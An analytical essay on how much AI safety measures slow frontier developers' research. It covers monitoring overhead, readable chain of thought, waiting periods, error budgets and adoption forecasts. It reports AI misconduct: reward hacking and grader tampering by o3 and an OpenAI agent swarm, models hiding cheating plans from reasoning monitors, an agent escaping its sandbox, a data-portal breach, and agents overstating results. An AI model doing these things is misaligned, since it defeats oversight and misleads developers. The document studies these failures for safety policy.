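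Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold.

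The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's findings as a reason to expect full automation soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have AI systems do its research without humans than have the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent, so their new dates may also be very inaccurate.

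### Effective serial speed

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a single scale for comparing very different safety measures. The scale is effective serial speed, a developer's rate of progress relative to its rate if it completely ignored the risk of its own AI causing a catastrophe. At 80 percent, progress that would have taken ten days takes twelve and a half.

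If a measure affects a fraction f of the work and makes that part take k times as long, then:

speed = 1 / (1 − f + f × k)

If a safety measure doubles the time needed for a fifth of the work, five days' work takes six. Research then proceeds at 1 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 83 percent, of its original speed.

Human review slows research by a larger proportion as AI gets faster. Suppose a person spends one hour reviewing work that took ten hours. Review takes 1 hour out of 11, or 9 percent, so effective serial speed is 91 percent of what it would be without review. If AI then does the same work in one hour and review still takes an hour, effective serial speed falls to 50 percent of what it would be without review.

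The company is still much better off than it was before AI, because the job takes two hours instead of eleven. But a rival that skips the review used to save only one hour out of eleven, and now it finishes in half the company's time. If AI did the work in six minutes, the rival would be eleven times as fast as the company.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applies similar reasoning to programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can't more than double the researcher's output. A company can test more ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before. Safety reviews add to the human steps that already hold research back.

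A developer can avoid some of the delay by letting the AI start its next job while a person reviews the last one. This works only if the next job doesn't depend on the result of the review, and the company still needs enough reviewers. Ten agents that each produce work needing an hour of review every hour would keep ten people busy. If people checked one job in ten, review would average six minutes per job and speed would recover to 91 percent of what it is without review, but nobody would look at the other nine jobs. An AI monitor could also read everything and pass the suspicious cases to people, much as Anthropic's low-compute probe passes a few exchanges to its larger classifier.

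### What monitoring costs

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and had put the extra compute for its new monitoring at about 20 percent. In October, METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, so the August figure may be out of date.

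How much a 20 percent overhead slows research depends on where the company finds the compute. Suppose the figure applies to all research computing and the company can't get more chips. Each chip then does 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of the research it did before. If the whole loss falls on experiments, Greenblatt's formula gives 0.83^0.45, so research runs at 92 percent of its original speed. If the company also has to cut the number of AI researchers it runs by the same proportion, the speed falls to 83 percent.

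The company could instead take the compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking extra safety compute from customers does not delay new capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays them and so gives safety research more time.

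Gan finds that taking compute from customers can provide most of the safety benefit. In a version of the model where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety research early cuts the chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capability research, lowered it by less than one percentage point more. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research can achieve, which nobody knows. Gan models research rather than monitoring, but monitoring involves the same choice of whose chips to use.

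If a safety measure makes research use more compute, a company can take that compute from customers and sell less now, or accept slower research and build its next model later. The compute that serves customers may not be enough to cover the overhead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical but realistic-looking example of a developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. A 20 percent overhead on the research would need another 13 percent of the company's compute. Taking all of that from customers would cut the compute that serves them by two-thirds.

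### Keeping the models' reasoning readable

A monitor can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, for signs that the model plans to cheat or cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting the company studied, a monitor that read the reasoning was substantially more effective than one that saw only actions and final answers.

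OpenAI also found that developers can use more compute to get more readable reasoning. A smaller model that thinks for longer can be about as capable as a large model that thinks briefly, and it is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its reasoning. It also needs more compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

Suppose the large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model a quarter of its size needs 6,000. The smaller model uses a quarter of the compute per token but six times as many tokens, so it needs 50 percent more compute. Even if it writes each token twice as fast, it takes three times as long to reach the answer. A company with enough chips can make up for the delay by running more agents at once, but not when each step has to wait for the one before.

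The outlook for readable reasoning was fairly good at the time. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made them materially harder to monitor.

OpenAI's researchers have since become more pessimistic. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning, two abilities that make them harder to monitor. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase control. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor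 through their written reasoning.

Customers may already have such a model. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

If this continues, the monitorability tax will rise. A developer that wants readable reasoning might have to give up a more efficient design or use a model much less capable than its best one. A rival that doesn't care about readability would be able to use both the more efficient design and its best model.

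### Permissions and security

Limited permissions and tighter security add more waiting time than compute. A developer might require an agent to ask before it starts a large training run or changes shared code. If someone approves within minutes, the delay is small. But if an agent working overnight asks at midnight and nobody answers until nine, it loses nine hours out of 24, which reduces its speed to 63 percent. The developer could pay people to approve requests at night, or let the agent do other work until morning.

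Security measures include keeping agents off the open internet and limiting who can copy a model's weights. These measures can make experiments harder to run, since an agent may need software or data it can't reach. Weak security can also slow research. OpenAI had to stop training its strongest models in September after an agent got out of its restricted environment. Better isolation that slowed research by 3 percent would take up 11 days a year, so it would save time overall if it prevented one two-week shutdown a year.

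### Why alignment research can bear a heavy tax

Safety measures matter less to speed when they apply to a small part of the work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for each new generation of models. Suppose this work would cost 1 percent of the new model's development budget if the AI researchers were unsafe and unrestricted. A 1,000 percent tax means that safe ones need 11 times the compute:

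1% + (1,000% × 1%) = 11%

If a developer spends 1 percent of its budget on alignment research, making that research 11 times as expensive would raise its total spending by only 10 percent. The developer could therefore use very thorough monitoring, or a much weaker model that it trusts, for this research.

Leike adds the condition that the new model must not carry a much higher performance tax than the last one, because otherwise the taxes compound across generations. He thinks the tax of a single solution that worked for all future models would hardly matter unless it pushed the total cost above what humanity could raise.

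Leike's calculation is about money, and the effect on time can differ. If alignment work takes 1 day of a 100-day project, and the tax stretches it to 11 days while everything else waits, the project takes 110 days and runs at 91 percent of its original speed. If the company can do the extra work in parallel on more chips, it may lose no time. Leike warns that delay still matters for alignment research, because if that research falls behind the models' capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate.

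The calculation also doesn't apply to capability research, where a 1,000 percent tax would be ruinous because that work uses most of a developer's research compute.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is a fixed time between training a new model and using it to build the next one. Anthropic CEO Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own models, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

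Amodei proposes a fixed waiting period because AI doesn't start improving itself at one clear moment. Anthropic has used models for years to do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. A waiting period lets companies use AI in research but limits how quickly one generation of models can help build the next.

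The effect of a mandatory wait before internal deployment depends on its details. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), posted under the name annawang, proposes that the wait begin when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait ends, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The minimum wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to find.

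Her rule would let a developer keep training the model during the wait. She considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. She would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule through many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

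### How much delay a waiting period causes

A 14-day wait doesn't stop research for 14 days, because staff continue with the best model that has already completed its wait. What they lose is the new model's extra speed:

time lost = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

Suppose safety measures delay a new model by 14 days, and the model would double the speed of research. The old model does as much in those 14 days as the new one would have done in 7, so the company loses 7 days. If the new model would make research only 10 percent faster, the company loses a little over one day. The delay applies to every later model too, so after five doublings of speed the company is 35 days behind.

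Detailed simulations give results of about this size. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over the research. It finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, estimates the delays to earlier milestones.

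| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two sets of results differ mainly because they measure delays to different milestones. Later milestones come after more generations of models, each of which adds to the delay. The results are consistent with each other, but they aren't independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that modelling is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets of delays are wrong too.

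In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting also causes slightly less delay under the 60-day rule (2.1 days) than under the 14-day rule (2.6 days). This is probably because a long wait slows progress so much that the model in use doesn't fall as far behind the newest one.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small even though six weeks is three times as long as the 14-day wait, because the pretraining delay happens once, while the simulations apply the wait to every new model. Research also continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

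Much of the cost to Anthropic may therefore be commercial. A six-week delay to a new model makes customers wait six more weeks, even if it hardly slows the company's research. A waiting period that restricts only the company's own use of a model can slow research while the model stays on sale.

Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He calls these assumptions generous. No law could start that soon, and Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. The figures for 14 days assume that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress. All of Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges.

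A waiting period also slows research less if better models don't speed it up very much. *AI Takeoff* (2026), by ronbodkin, argues that AI will be slow to learn to judge which experimental results will prove valuable in the real world, because that value is hard to measure. In his model, white-collar work is automated in February 2029 if this learning is slow and in June 2027 if it is fast. If human judgement remains the bottleneck, a company loses little by using a slightly older AI for two weeks.

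Even on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, a 60-day wait gives much less time than Amodei has said he wants. Gould and Bostock point out that he wrote of gaining "even an extra year or two". But the wait would also give the company time to find a dangerous flaw before the model helps build its successor.

Developers would probably have to do less research to gain a year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. In their example, the company would have to cut that research by about three-quarters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as a long deployment lag, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag does more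 in the long run.

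## Does the record predict that companies will accept that slowdown?

Companies will probably accept only part of that slowdown. The safety measures that paid for themselves in the past mostly protected the product's buyers. A company that uses AI for its own research is its own customer, so it has good reason to stop its agents from cheating or breaking things. It has much less reason to accept measures that mainly give everyone more time.

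### The company as its own customer

Developers train and test research agents on tasks that a program can score, and the agents sometimes score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR describes asking o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a faster program. The model found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that its program looked fast. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts.

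This kind of cheating costs a developer money. Suppose its agents test 1,000 ideas and 50 of them work. The agents report all 50, but they also claim success for a tenth of the 950 failures, which adds 95 false claims. About two-thirds of the reported successes are false. If staff spend $100,000 following up each one, the false claims waste $9.5 million. A checking system that caught 90 percent of them would save $8.55 million, or $8,550 per experiment, so the company would save money overall if checking cost less than that.

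Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) suggests that false claims are still a problem. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two models on one problem can't show how often agents exaggerate, but a manager who believed those write-ups might have built the next model on a method that brought little improvement.

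Developers have already reduced reward hacking for commercial reasons. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the models were 65 percent less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invite them. The figure is old and comes from the company itself, but customers who pay for working code still want honest agents, for the same reason that the developer's researchers do.

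Self-interest may lead a company to remove only the cheating it can see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

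Developers also have a selfish reason to worry about more than cheating, because an agent that sabotaged its developer's research would hurt the developer first. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. In the same prospectus, the company warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work and "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models".

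### What the 2026 incidents cost OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began as something close to reward hacking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

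Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

OpenAI has not published what either incident cost it. The direct damage was probably trivial for a company of its size. The larger effects were the work it stopped, the monitoring it added and the attention of governments. Monitoring that slowed research by 8 percent would take up about as much time as two two-week stoppages a year. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models twice in 2026 but hasn't said for how long, so those stoppages could have taken more or less time than the monitoring would.

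Anthropic's experience suggests that investors don't penalise a company much for safety incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Three weeks later, it sold its shares for more than it had first proposed.

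Amodei worries about a future swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable. In September he thought such a swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The small bills of 2026 give companies little financial warning of such a loss.

### Where self-interest stops

A company that wants reliable research will choose some checking, but not necessarily as much as the public needs. Suppose that without checks, a third of the results a company acts on are wrong. In the time it takes to do 100 units of research, it makes 67 units of real progress. Moderate checks slow the work to 85 percent of full speed but cut the errors to 5 percent, which gives 85 × 0.95, or about 81 units, so the company gains by slowing down. Stricter checks cut speed to 70 percent and errors to 1 percent, which gives only 69 units. The company will choose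 the moderate checks, even if only the strict ones would catch an agent that was secretly preparing to escape.

Customers won't push companies to slow down any further. They see the finished model but not the research behind it, so they can't tell whether anyone supervised the agents. Companies can win contracts with measures that protect customers from bad answers or data theft, but none advertises that a person approved each training run.

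Outsiders would also suffer most of the worst harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should write a second prospectus for the public, because the usual kind covers only what investors could lose. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover one of the largest disasters.

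A company automates its research mainly to speed it up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop" and as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage when agents can build and train new models themselves, and warns that this stage could make it harder for people to keep control.

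Press accounts of the filing describe a milder statement than a claim that the company must automate its research or lose. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. But if AI is becoming the fastest way to build the best models, the company faces much the same pressure under either version.

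Anthropic's contracts also make a slowdown harder to accept. Mills reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a default on one obligation could trigger others. If a late model reduces sales, Anthropic still has to pay for the chips, even if it uses the spare ones for safety research.

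### Predictions for each measure

The five features that separated the earlier cases can help predict which measures companies will accept, if we treat the company itself as the customer. The table leaves out one feature, whether rivals bear the same cost, because the forecasts assume that no law or government order requires any of these measures. The last column gives the chance that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will all be applying the measure to most of their automated research at the end of 2027.

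| Measure | Better research | Protects the company | Failure visible soon | Cheaper with engineering | Chance all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing agents not to cheat | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 95% |
| AI monitors that read agents' work | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | 80% |
| Isolation and limited permissions | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | 75% |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model | No | Partly | No | No | 15% |
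| Giving up ability to keep reasoning readable | No | Partly | No | Partly | 10% |
| Human review of most work | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | 5% |
| A 60-day wait | No | Partly | No | No | 3% |
| Halving the compute for capability research | No | No | No | No | 1% |

These percentages are judgements, not the output of a model, and the pattern behind them comes from only nine resolved cases.

The forecast about cheating is the most likely to hold, because all three companies already have a reason to do this work. The forecast about monitoring is less certain. A 20 percent overhead is a lot for something that only occasionally catches a problem, so the forecast depends on engineers reducing that overhead, as they did with the weapons classifiers. The forecast about isolation is nearly as likely to hold as the one about cheating, because an escape can stop a company's research, although staff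 will be tempted to loosen permissions that slow their own experiments.

Human review protects the company, but the record suggests that companies will be reluctant to accept it, because the faster agents work, the more it holds them back. Keeping reasoning readable could reduce a developer's sales as well as slow its research.

Anthropic's recent decisions are the best evidence against this pessimism. It delayed a training run and started a 14-day wait, though neither has an obvious commercial benefit. Mowshowitz had not expected Anthropic to slow down alone, which is reason to distrust confident forecasts, including the low ones in the table. But Anthropic chose two of the cheaper ways to slow down, and a measure counts here only if three companies adopt it.

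### How developers choose what to give up

These forecasts treat a company as if it weighed the benefits of each measure against its drawbacks. Redwood Research calls this the safety-usefulness tradeoff model. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can either invent measures that reduce risk with less loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

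The model fits best when the developer is reasonable but rushed, meaning that it agrees with the safety researcher about the dangers but feels unable to stop, perhaps because a careless competitor is a year behind. A bigger lead should make such a developer spend more on safety, because each further gain in speed matters less to it. Redwood thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, since advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

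In the other setting, the developer cares less about the danger, but people who disagree can put pressure on it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to resign unless the company makes changes. If the company will accept changes up to a certain cost, and the employees choose them, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most. The model still works because the people choosing the changes understand the danger.

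Anthropic's employees will also have some formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that gives staff other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board. Staff could use this power to defend a slowdown that the trust opposed, or to help the founders override a trust that wanted one.

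The model breaks down when the pressure comes from people with different priorities or a poor understanding of the risks. Suppose a developer will accept a 10 percent slowdown and has three options:

- a monitor that costs 5 percent and cuts the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points
- tighter permissions that cost 4 percent and cut it by 2 points
- a public review board that costs 5 percent and cuts it by half a point

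A developer that wanted safety would choose the monitor and the permissions, which together would slow it down by 9 percent and reduce the risk by 6 points. One that wanted to calm the public might instead choose the review board and the permissions, which would slow it down by the same amount but reduce the risk by only 2.5 points.

Redwood gives several ways this can happen. Managers may want to appease staff who haven't thought much about the problem. Outside assessors may focus on dangers they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly by what an inspector can verify, and companies will lobby to change them. A law that limited the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, but Redwood doubts any government will pass one. It expects companies to run risks of 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks a government that believed such a figure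 would do something far more drastic than set a limit.

Cost may therefore predict adoption less well than the table implies. A 14-day wait is easy to explain and fairly easy to check, which could make it more popular than a better monitor that outsiders can't judge. Redwood has favoured AI control, safeguards that should work even if the AI tries to get around them, partly because outsiders can test these more reliably than a model's motives. A commenter on its post replied that many monitors can be hacked, so agents that are better at hacking could remove much of the benefit.

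### When the tax rises

A company's past behaviour is also a poor guide if the amount of work needed to make AI systems safe is about to change. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats this amount, the safety tax, as a function of a system's capability, so it can rise or fall as developers move from one level of capability to the next.

A company that accepts taxes of up to 15 percent, but never more, would accept a 10 percent tax on each of five generations of models. If the tax were instead 2 percent on the first four generations and 42 percent on the fifth, the average would be the same, but the company would refuse the fifth tax, just when the danger is greatest. An observer could have learned almost nothing about that refusal from the company's first four decisions.

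Among the known costs of safety work, weapons classifiers have become much cheaper, while human review and readable reasoning are becoming relatively more expensive. The overall cost of safety work might fall again later if trustworthy AI systems take over most of it. The hardest period would then come before that handover, when AI does most of the research but people still have to check that they can trust it.

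Early safety research could lower that peak, but it needs suitable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because they couldn't deceive or scheme in any significant way. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

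### Would shared speed limits change the answer?

A company that waits 60 days loses 60 days of its lead if its rivals don't wait. If they all wait, nobody's lead changes, and the company still loses some income by getting better models later but no longer risks losing its customers for good. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. He is right about the advantage over rivals that follow the same rule, but not about the income lost from postponed sales.

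Anthropic has been asking for this kind of arrangement for months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Amodei's September plan was less demanding. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with China and others. He warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree.

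In his November essay, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development more generally. He would let states pass stronger laws and would keep existing liability rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

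OpenAI answered the same day. Lotz reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit is easier to support in advance than a waiting period, because it would cost a company no money until the company reached it, while a waiting period would cost money from the first new model. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to measure the intelligence of systems that may be smarter than the people testing them.

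Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, which makes their support for common rules believable. Each also has a selfish reason to want careful rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the company, even if its own models did not cause it. Still, a company gives up little by supporting a law that may never pass, and it can lobby for weak versions of the rules it praises.

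Critics object that the proposed waits are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks 85 is closer. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if research stopped during every 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days. Research won't stop, so Gould and Bostock put the delay at less than half that.

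Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly as practice, but disagrees with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so they want an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. If those failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

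A rule that companies are willing to accept might be almost strong enough if Amodei is right. If Lifland is right, it would fall far short, and the companies' support for it would matter much less. Neither has strong evidence about how long it takes to make a superhuman system safe, since nobody has done it. A waiting period that a government agency could lengthen would at least allow for the first figure being too low.

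A legal requirement would change the forecasts far more than any of the company's own incentives would. If American law required a 60-day wait, the chance that all three developers would comply would rise from 3 percent to perhaps 90 percent, although some would look for ways around it. Such a law probably has less than a 10 percent chance of being in force by the end of 2027, since even the SAFE AI Act would mostly take effect later.

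### Could an error budget work for research agents?

A waiting period delays every new model equally, however well the company's agents behave. An error budget would stop new releases only when failures passed an agreed limit. The company would count events such as false reports, attempts to avoid monitoring and use of forbidden systems. If the count passed the limit, the company could not use a more capable model for research until it had fixed the cause.

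This might appeal to teams that build new models, because they could keep their speed by making their agents better behaved. Agents also do so much work that minor failures should be common enough to measure. A developer whose agents complete a million tasks a month could allow 100 violations and know within weeks whether a new model was worse than the last.

The rule would penalize the company for improving its monitoring, because the company can count only the violations it detects. Suppose the agents commit 200 violations a month. If the monitor catches 40 percent, the company counts 80 and stays within its limit of 100. If the company then improves the monitor to catch 80 percent, it counts 160, which triggers a freeze.

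A developer could correct for this by planting known violations. If the monitor catches 20 of 50 planted violations, the developer can assume that it also catches about 40 percent of real ones, and estimate that 80 detections mean 200 violations. The developer would then exceed the limit with either monitor. But agents that hide their behaviour may be much harder to catch than the planted examples, which would make the estimate too low.

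The limit would also have to depend on the type of failure. A company can tolerate a few exaggerated reports, but it can't reasonably allow three escapes a year. For escapes, it would need to count near misses, and nobody yet knows how well those predict a serious attempt.

As at Google, managers could loosen the limit, and pressure from a rival would tempt them to. Embedded evaluators could remove some of that temptation if they planted the test violations themselves and the company couldn't change the limit without their consent. Developers will probably use something like an error budget for false reports, because those waste their own money. There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that all three will let an error budget stop them from using a new model by the end of 2027 without a law requiring it.
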